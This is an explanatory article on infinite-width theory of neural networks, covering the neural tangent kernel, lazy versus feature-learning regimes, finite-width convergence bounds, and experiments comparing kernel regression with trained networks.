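# Should infinite-width theory guide the design of practical deep learning algorithms?

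## What happens to a neural network as its width goes to infinity?

Infinite-width theory studies neural networks by letting the number of neurons in their layers grow without bound. Nobody can build such a network, but very large systems are often easier to describe than medium-sized ones. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, compare this step with the ideal gas law, which physicists derive for infinitely many molecules but which accurately describes real volumes of gas. From 2018 onward, researchers worked out how an infinitely wide network behaves during training as well as before it. Some then used the result to derive optimisers, exploration rules, architecture searches and learning-rate rules. Researchers disagree about how much to trust these designs on networks of real size, partly because there is more than one way to take the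 limit.

### Networks and how people train them

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. In the simplest design, the fully connected network, the input is a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image. Each neuron in the first hidden layer multiplies every input by a weight, adds up the products and passes the total through a fixed nonlinear function. A common choice is ReLU, which keeps positive totals unchanged and sets negative ones to zero. Each later hidden layer does the same with the outputs of the layer before it, and a final weighted sum produces the network's output. The network's width, n, is the number of neurons in a hidden layer, and its depth is the number of layers. The hidden neurons' values for a given input are the network's internal representation of that input, also called its features.

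Training means finding weights that give good answers. A loss function measures how bad the answers are, for instance by adding up the squared differences between the network's answers and the correct ones over a set of training examples. Practitioners start from random weights, usually drawn from a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution, and apply gradient descent. They compute how the loss would respond to a small change in each weight, move every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeat. The learning rate sets the size of the move. The loss is a non-convex function of the weights, so gradient descent could in principle get stuck far from the best solution. There is also no formula for the best weights (Favero, 2025, *The Physics of Data and Tasks*). Gradient descent still finds good weights, and explaining why was one of the main reasons for studying wide networks.

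Most of what happens in very wide networks follows from how sums grow with the number of terms. If n numbers of size 1 have random signs, they largely cancel and their total is about √n, but if they all have the same sign, the total is n. For a layer of 10,000 neurons, those totals are 100 and 10,000. Random initial weights produce sums that largely cancel, while training pushes all the weights toward a common goal, so its changes add up without cancelling.

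A parameterisation is a rule for how a network's initial weights, fixed multipliers and learning rates change with its width. The standard parameterisation draws each weight with a variance of one over the number of inputs to its neuron, and uses a single learning rate for all layers. This variance shrinks each term in a random sum of n terms by a factor of 1/√n, which is needed to stop the sum from growing with the width. The choice of parameterisation appears to matter little at any one width, but it matters when the network is made wider, and it determines the infinite-width limit.

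### The untrained network as a Gaussian process

Take a network with one hidden layer and a single output:

f(x) = (1/√n) Σᵢ aᵢ φ(wᵢ·x)

The sum runs over the n hidden neurons, φ is the nonlinear function, wᵢ is the vector of weights leading into neuron i, and aᵢ is the weight leading out of it. If all the weights are drawn independently from a Gaussian with mean zero and variance one, then for a fixed input x the output is a sum of n independent random terms with the same distribution, divided by √n. By the central limit theorem, the distribution of f(x) over random draws of the weights tends to a Gaussian as n grows.

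The same theorem covers several inputs at once. Pick any finite set of inputs, and the outputs there tend to a joint Gaussian distribution. A random function with this property is a Gaussian process, and its covariance function, or kernel, describes it completely (the mean is zero). For this network the kernel is

K(x, x′) = the average, over random w, of φ(w·x) φ(w·x′)

If two images activate the same random neurons, their outputs have a large covariance, so a randomly drawn network tends to give them similar outputs. The kernel measures how similar two images are, and the description no longer includes the individual weights.

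Lee, Bahri and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Neural Networks as Gaussian Processes*, credit this argument to Radford Neal, who made it in 1994 for networks with one hidden layer. Williams, in *Computing with infinite networks*, pointed out that Neal had proved the limit exists without giving the covariance function needed to compute with it, and supplied that function for certain networks. Lee and colleagues then extended the argument to any depth by induction. Once the first hidden layer is infinitely wide, the sums arriving at the second layer are independent Gaussian processes. Making the second layer infinitely wide then gives the same result for the third. A fixed rule determines each layer's kernel from the kernel K of the layer below, and for a pair of inputs x and x′ it uses only K(x, x), K(x, x′) and K(x′, x′).

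The kernel K can be used to make predictions without training a network. If X is the set of training inputs and y their correct answers, Bayesian updating of the Gaussian process gives the prediction K(x, X) [K(X, X) + σ²I]⁻¹ y for a new input x, where σ² is the variance of the assumed noise in the answers. It also gives a formula for the prediction's uncertainty. Lee and colleagues tested this method on MNIST (images of handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes). As ordinary trained networks grew wider, their accuracy approached that of the Gaussian process, and the uncertainty computed from the process closely tracked the errors. The theorem does not guarantee this agreement, because it concerns random networks before training, and gradient descent is a different procedure from Bayesian updating.

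### The neural tangent kernel

*Neural Tangent Kernel* (Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler, 2018) extended the description to training. The derivation is short, and a survey with the same main title (Golikov, Pokonechnyy and Korviakov, 2022) presents it using only the chain rule.

Write θ for the list of all the weights, and let the loss be half the sum of squared errors over the training examples. Take the steps of gradient descent to be so small that training becomes a continuous flow in time t, with the learning rate absorbed into the unit of time. The weights then move according to

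dθ/dt = Σⱼ (yⱼ − f(xⱼ)) ∇f(xⱼ)

where ∇f(xⱼ) lists how strongly the output at training input xⱼ responds to each weight. Now ask how the output at some other input x changes while this goes on. By the chain rule it changes at the rate ∇f(x) · dθ/dt, which gives

df(x)/dt = Σⱼ Θ(x, xⱼ) (yⱼ − f(xⱼ)), with Θ(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′)

The function Θ is the neural tangent kernel (NTK), which determines how training on one example changes the network's output on another. If the output on xⱼ is too low by 0.5, that error pushes the output on x upward at a rate of 0.5 times Θ(x, xⱼ), so it has little effect when the kernel is near zero.

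Nothing so far involves an approximation or a large width. The equation holds for any differentiable model, and for a finite network researchers call Θ the empirical NTK. The difficulty is that Θ depends on the weights, and the weights are moving. One way to remove the difficulty is to replace the network by its linearisation around the initial weights θ₀:

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀) · (θ − θ₀)

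This model is linear in the weights. It is still a complicated nonlinear function of the input x, because ∇f(x; θ₀) is one. Its gradient never changes, so its kernel never changes either, and the training equation becomes a linear differential equation with an exact solution:

fₜ(x) = f₀(x) + Θ(x, X) Θ(X, X)⁻¹ [I − exp(−Θ(X, X) t)] (y − f₀(X))

If the matrix Θ(X, X) of similarities between training examples is positive definite, the exponential dies away and the network ends at

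f(x) = f₀(x) + Θ(x, X) Θ(X, X)⁻¹ (y − f₀(X))

This is kernel regression on the difference between the correct answers and the untrained network's outputs. A formula gives the result at any point in training, without running the training.

The solution also separates the error into patterns that shrink independently, each at a speed set by an eigenvalue of the kernel. Jacot and colleagues computed the first three eigenvalues for a batch of 512 MNIST digits as 0.0457, 0.00108 and 0.00078. The first pattern is almost a constant function, so a network in this regime corrects its overall average about forty times as fast as it learns the first distinction between digits. Patterns with small eigenvalues tend to be noisy, which gives a theoretical reason for the old practice of stopping training early.

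Two theorems in the same paper connect this to neural networks. The first is that, as the hidden layers of a fully connected network grow to infinite width one after another, its NTK at initialisation converges to a fixed function that doesn't depend on the random draw of the weights. That function depends only on the depth, the nonlinearity and the variance of the initial weights. The second is that the kernel then stays constant during training. The proof assumes a smooth nonlinearity and a scaling of the weights known as the NTK parameterisation. In this limit the linearisation becomes exact. Researchers call this kind of training the kernel regime, or lazy training.

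Jacot and colleagues also compared the kernels of finite networks of depth four, at widths of 500 and 10,000, before training and after 200 steps. The narrower network's kernel had visibly inflated, while the wider one's had barely changed. Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models Under Gradient Descent*, measured the weights themselves. They trained ReLU networks with three hidden layers on 128 MNIST images for 131,072 steps, at a range of widths n. The relative change in the first and last layers' weights fell as 1/√n, and the change in the weights between hidden layers fell faster, as 1/n. There are n² weights between two hidden layers and only a multiple of n at either end, so each weight between hidden layers needs to change less.

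### What the kernel regime offered to designers

A network that behaves like kernel regression is attractive to people who build learning algorithms. *On the Disconnect Between Theory and Practice of Neural Networks* (Wenger, Dangel and Kristiadi, 2023) lists the advantages and then tests them.

Training becomes a convex problem. With a squared loss, the loss surface is a single bowl, with no suboptimal local minima to trap gradient descent. Fast, well-understood methods exist for such problems, particularly second-order methods, which use the curvature of the loss as well as its slope. If real networks were close to the kernel regime, these methods should far outperform plain gradient descent on them.

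Uncertainty gets a formula. An ordinary network gives an answer with no reliable indication of how far to trust it. Kernel regression has the same form as prediction with a Gaussian process, and a Gaussian process comes with a variance:

Θ(x, x) − Θ(x, X) Θ(X, X)⁻¹ Θ(X, x)

The variance is large where x doesn't resemble any of the training examples. An algorithm that chooses which action to try next could use this variance to decide where to explore.

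The covariance of the untrained network is K, the kernel from the central limit theorem. Wenger and colleagues describe the NTK, Θ, as this covariance, but Θ and K are different functions. Lee and colleagues derived how the predictions of infinitely wide networks vary across random initialisations after full training. Their expression contains both kernels, and they conclude that gradient descent does not produce samples from the Bayesian posterior of any probabilistic model when it trains all the layers, though it does when it trains only the last one. So the mean prediction of kernel regression follows from the theory of training, but the error bar above also requires a decision to treat Θ as a prior. That error bar may still be useful.

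The third attraction concerns networks that learn one task after another, which tend to forget the earlier ones. According to the training equation, this happens because an update on an example xⱼ from the new task changes the network's output on an old input x by an amount proportional to the kernel Θ(x, xⱼ). If the kernel is fixed, it provides a constant measure of similarity between tasks, which a designer can use to predict how much a new task will damage performance on an old one, and perhaps to prevent the damage.

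Golikov and colleagues point out that inverting Θ(X, X) takes time proportional to the cube of the number of training examples, so the direct approach works up to about 10,000 examples and becomes infeasible at about 100,000. This rules out naively replacing large networks with the formula, but researchers could still use it to decide how to train them.

### The limit depends on the scaling

The one-hidden-layer network shows why the kernel stays fixed during training in the infinite-width limit, and how small a change would let it move. With the output factor kept at 1/√n, the gradient with respect to an output weight aᵢ is φ(wᵢ·x)/√n, so a stretch of training moves that weight by an amount of order 1/√n from an initial size of order 1. The same is true of the incoming weights. Leaving aside constants that depend on the data, a typical weight moves by about 10% of its initial size at n =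 100, and by about 1% at n = 10,000.

The output still changes by an amount that doesn't shrink as the network widens. Each of the n weights moves by 1/√n, and its effect on the output is scaled by another 1/√n. The movements all reduce the same errors, so their effects add up instead of cancelling, giving a total of n × (1/√n) × (1/√n) = 1. The terms that the linearisation drops involve products of two movements, so they total n × (1/√n) × (1/√n) × (1/√n) = 1/√n, which vanishes as the network widens. Lee and colleagues proved that a deep network trained below a threshold learning rate stays within a distance of order 1/√n of its linearisation.

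Suppose the output factor is instead 1/n, and the learning rate is multiplied by n to compensate. The gradient with respect to each weight is of order 1/n, so each weight moves by an amount of order 1, and the output changes by an amount of order n × 1 × (1/n) = 1. Training therefore lowers the loss at a comparable speed. But every weight moves by a fixed fraction of its own size, however wide the network is, and the terms the linearisation drops no longer vanish.

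| | Output factor 1/√n, fixed learning rate | Output factor 1/n, learning rate raised by n |
|---|---|---|
| Output before training | about 1 | about 1/√n |
| Movement of a typical weight, n = 100 | about 10% | about its own size |
| Movement of a typical weight, n = 10,000 | about 1% | about its own size |
| Change in the output | about 1 | about 1 |
| Terms dropped by linearisation | about 1/√n | about 1 |

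The two columns begin with the same effective kernel. In both, the learning rate times the gradient products equals an average over neurons of an expression in aᵢ and wᵢ, and for large n this average is the same in both columns. During training, the aᵢ and wᵢ in the left-hand column hardly change, so the kernel stays fixed. In the right-hand column they change by as much as their own size, so the kernel changes too.

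With the factor 1/√n, training also shifts the value of each hidden neuron on a given image by about 1/√n, and in the limit not at all. The network learns by recombining the random features it had at initialisation. Feature learning means a change in the internal representations during training. Simon and colleagues remark that people dispute the exact definition, but everyone agrees that the hidden values for a given input must at least change. In the kernel limit they don't, and Simon and colleagues take this as a sign that the kernel limit is probably the wrong one to study.

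Results on the standard parameterisation, the one most practitioners use, seem to conflict. Golikov and colleagues show that the initial kernel grows in proportion to the width n and cannot be expected to stay constant, whereas Lee and colleagues report that their linearisation result holds for standard networks too. The difference lies in the learning rate. If the learning rate stays fixed as the width grows, the steps eventually become too large and training diverges. If it is lowered in proportion to 1/n to keep training stable, the network approaches the kernel regime. Jacot and colleagues give a consistent conversion, in which a learning rate of 1.0 in their scaling behaves much like a rate of 0.01 in a conventional network of width 100.

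### Laziness without width

Nothing in the kernel regime is peculiar to very wide networks. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, the paper that gave lazy training its name, argue that the cause is scale. Training is lazy when the loss falls a long way before the model's gradient has changed noticeably. For a squared loss they show that this happens whenever the following quantity is much smaller than one:

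(distance from the initial output to the target) × (size of the second derivative) / (size of the first derivative)²

If a model's output starts at zero, multiplying it by a large constant α leaves the initial distance to the target unchanged. The second derivative grows by α and the squared first derivative by α², so the distance times the second derivative, divided by the squared first derivative, falls as 1/α. Almost any differentiable model, of any size, therefore becomes lazy when its output is multiplied by a large enough number. Intuitively, when the output is scaled up, each parameter needs to change only slightly for the model to reach the target.

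Chizat and colleagues also show that a network with one hidden layer becomes lazy as its width n grows if its output factor shrinks more slowly than 1/n. The factor 1/√n is one example. At the critical scaling of 1/n, the network behaves differently.

Simon and colleagues reproduce a demonstration from that paper at one fixed width. A "teacher" network with three hidden neurons defines the correct answers on two-dimensional inputs, and a "student" network with n = 200 hidden neurons learns to match it. The student's output is multiplied by α/n. With α = 0.1, the student's weights grow a lot during training and gather around the directions of the teacher's three neurons. With α = 30, the weights barely move, though the loss still goes down. The kernel scaling 1/√n corresponds to α of about 14 at this width, so the lazy student is somewhat beyond it. Width alone therefore doesn't determine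 which of the two students the kernel theory describes.

In the original experiment, Chizat and colleagues used 20 neurons and varied the size of the initial random weights instead of an output multiplier, which is nearly equivalent for this kind of network. To test how laziness affects generalisation, they trained a student with 50 neurons on 1,000 examples with 100-dimensional inputs. The error on fresh data rose as the initial weights grew, then levelled off at the error of the linearised model. When they widened the student, it generalised poorly with an output factor of 1/√n, but its test error stayed close to zero with 1/n. Only three directions in the input space determine the right answer in this task, so a network that can turn its neurons toward them has a large advantage over one that must rely on random directions. The experiment doesn't show whether feature learning helps as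 much with photographs and text.

### A scale from lazy to rich

If both limits exist, one would like to know whether there are others. Karkada (2024), in *The lazy (NTK) and rich (μP) regimes*, answers with a counting argument on a network of three linear layers. Each layer has an initial weight size and a multiplier that sets the size of its gradient, which makes six settings to choose, and the amount by which each layer's output changes in a training step adds three more unknowns. Karkada then imposes three demands on training:

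- The network's output should change at a rate that does not depend on the width.
- The change in each layer's output should contribute to lowering the loss.
- Each layer's own weight update should have a non-negligible part in that change, so that no layer is a passenger.

These amount to six constraints. Keeping the initial values of the two hidden layers at a sensible size removes two more degrees of freedom, leaving one, which Karkada calls richness, r. The total change in a hidden layer of n neurons scales as n to the power r, where r runs from 0 to 1/2, so a single neuron changes by about n to the power r − 1/2.

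At r = 0, each neuron changes by about 1/√n, as in the kernel regime. At r = 1/2, the change does not shrink with width. This is the limit behind muP, the maximal update parameterisation, which sets initial weights and learning rates layer by layer so that every layer keeps learning features as the width grows. At r = 1/4, a neuron changes by about 10% at a width of 10,000 and by about 1% at a width of 100 million. Richness therefore varies smoothly with r in a network of any given size, but in the infinite-width limit every value of r below 1/2 gives lazy training and only r = 1/2 avoids it. The argument applies to a linear network near its initialisation and does not cover the quality of the final solution, but Karkada notes that Yang and Hu proved the main results rigorously in 2021.

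The feature-learning limit is much harder to calculate with than the kernel limit. For one hidden layer, theorists track the distribution of a and w across all the neurons. Huang and Deng (2026), in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, give the resulting equation, in which the change in each neuron's weights depends on the weights of all the others. It is a nonlinear partial differential equation, and it has no general solution like the kernel regression formula, which is exact but describes a network that does not learn features. According to Favero, progress has come mostly for networks with two layers of weights, and predicting how well such networks generalise usually requires strong assumptions about the data.

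### What guidance from a limit would mean

A designer who relies on the kernel limit treats a finite network as if its kernel were constant and uses formulas from kernel regression to design an optimiser, estimate error bars or predict forgetting. This is reasonable to the extent that the network's kernel, given its actual depth, width and data, stays constant throughout training.

The feature-learning limit offers a different kind of guidance. It supplies a rule for changing the learning rates and initial weights as the width changes, but hardly any formula to borrow. The hope is that a wide network will train like a narrow one, and that settings found with little compute on a small model will also work for a large one. The rule could succeed even if no real network came close to the predictions of the infinite one, because it only requires the best settings to stay roughly the same across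 widths.

In either case, a method may work for reasons unrelated to its derivation. Wenger and colleagues doubt that kernel theory should inform the choice of algorithms, but they do not claim that kernel-inspired methods always perform worse than their rivals. They object to using the kernel regime to explain why the methods perform better when they do. To say that a limit guided a design well, one would have to show that the design beats what people would have used without the theory, and that the property it takes from the limit holds in the finite network where it does better.

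## How wide must a network be before the kernel theorems apply?

Lee and colleagues proved that the distance between a trained network of width n and its linearisation is at most C/√n for some constant C, once n is large enough. Quadrupling the width halves this bound. But the theorem doesn't give a value for C, and the necessary width depends on it. To guarantee an error of at most 0.1, a network needs 100 neurons per layer if C is 1, and 100 million if C is 1,000.

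C doesn't change with n, but it can depend on the depth L, the number of training examples m, and how hard those examples are to tell apart. Theorists measure that difficulty by λ, the smallest eigenvalue of the limiting kernel matrix Θ(X, X), which corresponds to the pattern of error that shrinks most slowly. If two training images are almost identical, so are their rows in the matrix, and λ is close to zero. The bound in *Wide neural networks* (2023) is roughly inversely proportional to λ, so halving λ doubles the bound, and offsetting that takes about four times as many neurons.

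The kernel formula inverts the kernel matrix, so an error of 0.01 in the kernel is harmless next to an eigenvalue of 1 but can swamp an eigenvalue of 0.001. *Loop Corrections in Random Feature Models* (2026) measured this effect in networks that train only their last layer, at widths from 256 to 2,048. The experiment added a constant γ to every eigenvalue, as the noise variance does in the Gaussian process formula. With γ = 1, the kernel's random error never reached the size at which small corrections to the infinite-width limit become unreliable, but with γ = 0.001, in some settings it always did. A moderately wide network with enough regularisation can therefore be closer to its limit than a wider one without it.

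### What the proofs ask for

*On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net* (Arora, Du and colleagues, 2019) gave one of the first finite-width bounds on the kernel's distance from its infinite-width limit. For a ReLU network with L hidden layers, a width of order L⁶/ε⁴, times a logarithm, is enough to bring the kernel at initialization within (L + 1)ε of its limit. In the paper's scaling, the limiting kernel of a unit-length input with itself is L + 1, so ε is a relative error. For three hidden layers and an error of 10%, L⁶/ε⁴ is 729 × 10,000, or about 7 million, before the logarithm and an unstated constant. Halving ε multiplies this width by 16, so the bound on the error shrinks only as n^(−1/4), where n is the width. The central limit theorem suggests that the actual error shrinks faster, as 1/√n.

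That theorem concerns the untrained network. For the trained one, Arora and colleagues proved that a sufficiently wide network matches the predictions of kernel regression to any chosen accuracy. Their theorem requires the width to exceed an unspecified polynomial in L, m, 1/λ and a few other quantities.

Du, Lee and colleagues (2018) proved in *Gradient Descent Finds Global Minima of Deep Neural Networks* that gradient descent reaches zero training loss if the width is at least of order m⁴ times a factor exponential in the depth, where m is the number of training examples. For residual networks, in which each layer adds a small correction to its input, the exponential factor drops to L², where L is the depth. They quote a requirement of order m³⁰L³⁰ from a concurrent proof by Allen-Zhu and colleagues, but warn that the two papers make different assumptions and can't be compared fairly. With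 1,000 training examples, m⁴ is a trillion and m³⁰ is 10⁹⁰.

### A proof with its constants written out

Zhu (2026), in *Verifying and Strengthening Neural Tangent Kernel Theory*, wrote the convergence proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, so every constant had to be stated explicitly. The network has one hidden layer of n tanh neurons, an output factor of 1/√n and a squared loss. Its neurons come in identical pairs, one with output weight +1 and the other with −1, so the untrained output is exactly zero.

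The argument starts with the untrained kernel, which is an average over n/2 independent pairs of neurons. An average of many independent terms is rarely far from its expectation, and the matrix version of Bernstein's inequality bounds the probability of a large deviation. If the network is wide enough, the smallest eigenvalue of its initial kernel is therefore at least λ/2 with high probability.

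If the kernel then moves by less than λ/4 during training, its smallest eigenvalue stays above λ/4, and the squared error shrinks at least as fast as exp(−λt/2). This limits how far the weights can travel, because a neuron's speed is at most proportional to the current error divided by √n. Adding up the speeds over training gives a total movement of at most order m/(λ√n). When n is large, the neurons therefore hardly move, so the kernel hardly changes, as the argument assumed.

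Zhu avoids this apparent circularity by considering the first moment at which the weights would leave the region that the argument requires. Up to that moment all the bounds hold, and they keep the weights strictly inside the region, so the weights never leave it.

The width condition follows from the definitions in Zhu's Lean code. For tanh, inputs of length one and labels of ±1:

- Each neuron moves by at most 12m/(λ√n).
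- The kernel matrix moves by at most 14m times as much, or 168m²/(λ√n).
- This must be less than λ/4, so √n must exceed 672m²/λ².
- Squaring gives n > 451,584 × m⁴/λ⁴.

Zhu drew ten sets of 16 random inputs in eight dimensions and estimated λ at between 0.048 and 0.066. For the smallest value, m⁴/λ⁴ is 65,536 divided by 0.0000053, or about 12 billion. The constant raises this to about 5.6 quadrillion neurons. Using unrounded values, Zhu gets 5.4 quadrillion for the smallest λ and 2.5 quadrillion for the median. For 32 inputs in 16 dimensions, Zhu gets 10 to 55 quadrillion. Zhu says that nobody trains networks anywhere near this size.

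The constant accounts for a factor of nearly half a million in the required width. It is the square of 672, the combined factor from a few conservative inequalities. If one of them overestimates the drift tenfold, the required width is a hundred times too large. Zhu found a similar overestimate in the first step, where a sharper, long-known measure of variance cuts the estimated width about fiftyfold for 16 inputs. The full theorem does not use this measure yet, but using it would make little difference, because the first step needs only 180 to 270 million neurons even without it, and nearly all of the required width comes from the drift.

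### Sufficient widths are not necessary widths

The theorem guarantees kernel behaviour above these widths but doesn't rule it out in narrower networks. The real threshold is probably far lower.

The drift bound assumes the worst case, in which every neuron's movement pushes the kernel in the same direction. In Zhu's network, the two neurons of a pair have opposite output weights, so gradient descent begins by moving their incoming weights in opposite directions, and the main effects on the kernel cancel. The remaining change is of the order of the movement squared, or 1/n. In an ordinary network, the output weights have random signs, which leaves a change of the same order. Lee and colleagues proved an upper bound of order 1/√n on the kernel's change, but the changes they measured were closer to 1/n. If the drift bound in Zhu's theorem shrank as 1/n with the same constants, the theorem would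 require about 75 million neurons for 16 inputs. A proof of the faster rate would have its own constants, so this figure only illustrates how much the exponent matters.

*Quantitative convergence of trained single layer neural networks to Gaussian processes* (Mosig García, Agazzi and Trevisan, 2025) had already proved a bound that requires much less width. For one hidden layer, it bounds the squared distance between the distribution of a trained network's output, over random initialisations, and the Gaussian process predicted by the limit, at order log(n)/n. The minimum width for this theorem grows roughly as m³/λ², compared with m⁴/λ⁴ for Zhu's. With Zhu's 16 inputs and λ = 0.048, the minimum is about 5 billion neurons, a million times fewer than Zhu's theorem requires. Even above that width, the bound contains constants with no stated values, and one of its terms grows as the eighth power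 of the training time. Mosig García and colleagues do not know whether the actual distance grows that way. They also trained 10,000 networks at each of several widths from 2 to 256, and the distance fell steadily as a power of the width. These networks had a single training example, so the experiment confirms the rate but does not show what width a realistic dataset needs.

Lee and colleagues, using more data, found that a network with five hidden layers of 2,048 neurons, trained on 256 images, followed its linearisation closely. A residual network with 1,024 channels (the convolutional counterpart of width) did the same when trained on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. They used small learning rates in most of these experiments, so the results may not hold for ordinary training.

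They also found that a network's own initial kernel predicted its training better than the infinite-width kernel did. In a network of width n, the kernel drifts by about 1/n during training, but its initial difference from the infinite-width kernel is about 1/√n. Ignoring constants, at a width of 10,000 the drift is 0.01% and the initial difference is 1%. An algorithm that computes the empirical NTK needs only the drift to be small, while one that uses the infinite-width formula also needs the initial difference to be small.

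Theorists can also compute the leading correction to the infinite-width limit instead of just bounding the error. Guillen, Misof and Gerken (2025) did this for the kernel's statistics in *Finite-Width Neural Tangent Kernels from Feynman Diagrams*, and their corrected predictions matched randomly sampled networks at widths of about 20 and above.

In *Gradient Descent Finds Global Minima for Generalizable Deep Neural Networks*, Kawaguchi and Huang (2019) proved that gradient descent can reach a global minimum when the number of weights grows only linearly with the number of training examples. They also proved that the number of weights can't grow more slowly than this, apart from a logarithmic factor. The large widths in the earlier theorems were therefore not necessary for zero training loss. But a network can reach zero loss without behaving like kernel regression, so this result doesn't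 lower the width needed for the kernel regime.

### Depth divided by width

All these bounds give the width n required at a fixed depth. Hanin and Nica (2019), in *Finite Depth and Width Corrections to the Neural Tangent Kernel*, let both depth and width grow and found that the ratio of depth to width controls the kernel. They studied fully connected ReLU networks with random weights. At each layer, the weights make the signal larger or smaller than average by a relative amount of order 1/√n. These random factors multiply, so after L layers the logarithm of the signal's size has a variance proportional to L/n.

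For the kernel Θ(x, x) of an input with itself, they proved that

(average of Θ²) / (average of Θ)² ≈ exp(5L/n)

up to constant factors, where the averages run over random initialisations. The average of Θ itself doesn't depend on the width at all. For a width of 1,000, the exponential is 1.05 at 10 layers, 1.6 at 100 layers and about 150 at 1,000 layers. A network ten times as wide and ten times as deep has the same value, so it is no closer to having a predictable kernel. If the layers have different widths, the sum of 1/width over the layers replaces L/n. One layer of 10 neurons then counts as much as 100 layers of 1,000.

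Hanin and Nica also calculated how much the first training step changes the kernel. For a batch of one example, the relative change is of order L²/(n n₀) × exp(5L/n) per unit of learning rate, where n₀ is the number of inputs. At a fixed depth this falls as 1/n, like the drift that Lee and colleagues measured. If depth, width and input size all grow in proportion, it doesn't fall. The kernel remains random at initialisation and moves during training, however large the network, even under the scaling that makes shallow networks lazy. Training becomes numerically unstable when L/n is large, so Hanin and Nica conjecture that the interesting case is when L/n is small but nonzero, and the network is stable but still learns some features.

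The kernel also depends on the order in which theorists take the limits. *Exact Convergence Rates of the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2019) takes width to infinity first, then depth, and concludes that the resulting kernel is trivial and can't explain how well deep networks perform. St-Arnaud (2025), in *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel*, disputes that conclusion. Whether or not this kernel is trivial, it differs from the one that appears when depth and width grow together, which is random and changes during training. A real network with 50 layers of 1,000 neurons could be an early member of either sequence, so the network alone doesn't determine which limit to use.

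The variance of the initial weights also matters. It determines whether successive layers make two different inputs more alike (the ordered phase) or less alike (the chaotic phase). Seleznova (2024) showed in *Analyzing Training Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* that the kernel's variability grows exponentially with depth in the chaotic phase and on the boundary between the two, but not in the ordered phase. The kernel of a deep network can stay constant during training only in the ordered phase. The kernel theorems can therefore apply to one network but not to another with the same depth and width, if their initial weights have different variances.

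### Recurrent networks reach the limit's edge sooner

A recurrent network reads a sequence by applying the same weight matrix at every step, so a long sequence makes it very deep. Seleznova (2026), in *How Long Does Infinite Width Last?*, worked out exactly when the infinite-width approximation fails for the linear version, which is a building block of some recent sequence models. The hidden state is a list of n numbers, multiplied at each step by a random n × n matrix whose entries have variance 1/n. Infinite-width theory predicts that the average squared size of the state stays at 1 for ever. At finite width, after c√n steps, it is close to

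(2/c²) sinh(c²/2)

| Steps at width 10,000 | c | Infinite-width prediction | Finite-width value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 1 | 1.04 |
| 200 | 2 | 1 | 1.8 |
| 300 | 3 | 1 | 10 |

An ordinary feedforward network draws a new matrix for each layer, and its average signal stays near 1 even when the depth is comparable with the width n. Reusing one matrix reinforces the same directions at every step, so the breakdown comes after about √n steps instead of about n layers. Infinite-width theory predicts the same behaviour for both kinds of network.

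The standard Glorot initialisation sets the weight variance to 1/n, where n is the network's width, because this keeps signals stable at infinite width. Seleznova shows that in long recurrences, signals stop being stable after around √n steps. The exact formula is for complex-valued weights, but real weights give signals at least as large, and in simulations signals grew faster in ReLU recurrences than in linear ones. These results are all for untrained networks.

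### Data divided by width

The kernel limit also holds the dataset fixed while the width grows. Baglioni, Keup and colleagues (2026) point out in *Kernel Renormalization in Bayesian Deep Neural Networks* that real networks are large, but usually not compared with the number of training examples. This could matter because a finite network's kernel can have a much lower rank than the infinite-width kernel. With one hidden layer of n neurons, the untrained network's kernel K is a sum of n rank-one matrices. If n is 200 and there are 1,000 training images, at least 800 of K's 1,000 eigenvalues are zero, whereas those of the infinite-width kernel are typically all positive. The NTK is less affected because it is a sum over the network's weights, which far outnumber its neurons. But Lee and colleagues also found that the gap between a network and its linearisation grew with the size of the dataset,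 and that extra width could offset this growth.

Baglioni and colleagues therefore let the number of training examples and the width grow together in a fixed ratio. They study Bayesian networks, which average over all weights that fit the data reasonably well, instead of following gradient descent. Their approximate theory uses a modified version of the infinite-width kernel K. For a fully connected network with a single output, the modification requires at most one number per layer, which the data determine. They tested the theory on MNIST with 200 neurons per layer, up to about ten layers and around a thousand training examples. It predicted the test error almost perfectly (R² = 0.999) at sizes where the ordinary infinite-width prediction was inaccurate.

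The agreement breaks down when the network is deep and the dataset is large. A fixed ratio of data to width may also be the wrong limit for deep networks. Their number of weights grows as the square of the width, so they might be able to use datasets that grow faster than the width. Baglioni and colleagues describe limits with such datasets as unexplored and expect them to be extremely difficult to study for real data.

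## Do trained networks of ordinary width behave like the kernel limit?

The convergence theorems don't establish how networks of practical size behave, so researchers trained such networks and compared them with their kernels, mostly between 2018 and 2022. They mainly used small images because kernel regression requires a lot of computation. For some convolutional networks, computing the kernel for all of CIFAR-10 took about 1,200 GPU hours.

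### Kernel regression against trained networks

*Finite Versus Infinite Neural Networks* (Lee, Schoenholz and colleagues, 2020) compared three architectures with their kernels on CIFAR-10. One was a fully connected network with three layers of 2,048 neurons. The other two were convolutional networks, which slide the same small set of weights across an image. Each had eight layers of 512 channels. One flattened its final grid of features into a list, and the other averaged each feature over the whole image, a step called pooling.

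The base comparison uses networks trained on a squared loss with a small, constant learning rate and no regularisation. Under these conditions a wide enough network should match its kernel. The table gives test accuracy for networks in the standard parameterisation.

| Architecture | One network | Average of 64 networks | NTK | Gaussian process kernel K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 47.8% | 58.1% | 58.1% | 58.6% |
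| Convolutional, no pooling | 56.7% | 67.3% | 66.6% | 66.7% |
| Convolutional, pooling | 80.3% | 84.1% | 77.0% | 78.0% |

The NTK beat a single network by about ten points in the first two rows and lost by about three in the third. Lee and colleagues say in their summary that kernels beat fully connected networks but lose to convolutional ones. Under the base conditions, however, the kernels lost only to the network with pooling. The comparison also slightly favours the kernels, because they had a tuned regularisation constant and the base networks had none.

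Most of the kernels' advantage comes from averaging. A trained network's output depends on its random initial weights, whereas kernel regression gives the mean prediction. Averaging the outputs of 64 networks removed most of this randomness and raised accuracy to the kernel's level, both for fully connected networks and for convolutional networks without pooling. With pooling, the averaged networks were seven points more accurate than the kernel, so randomness can't explain that gap.

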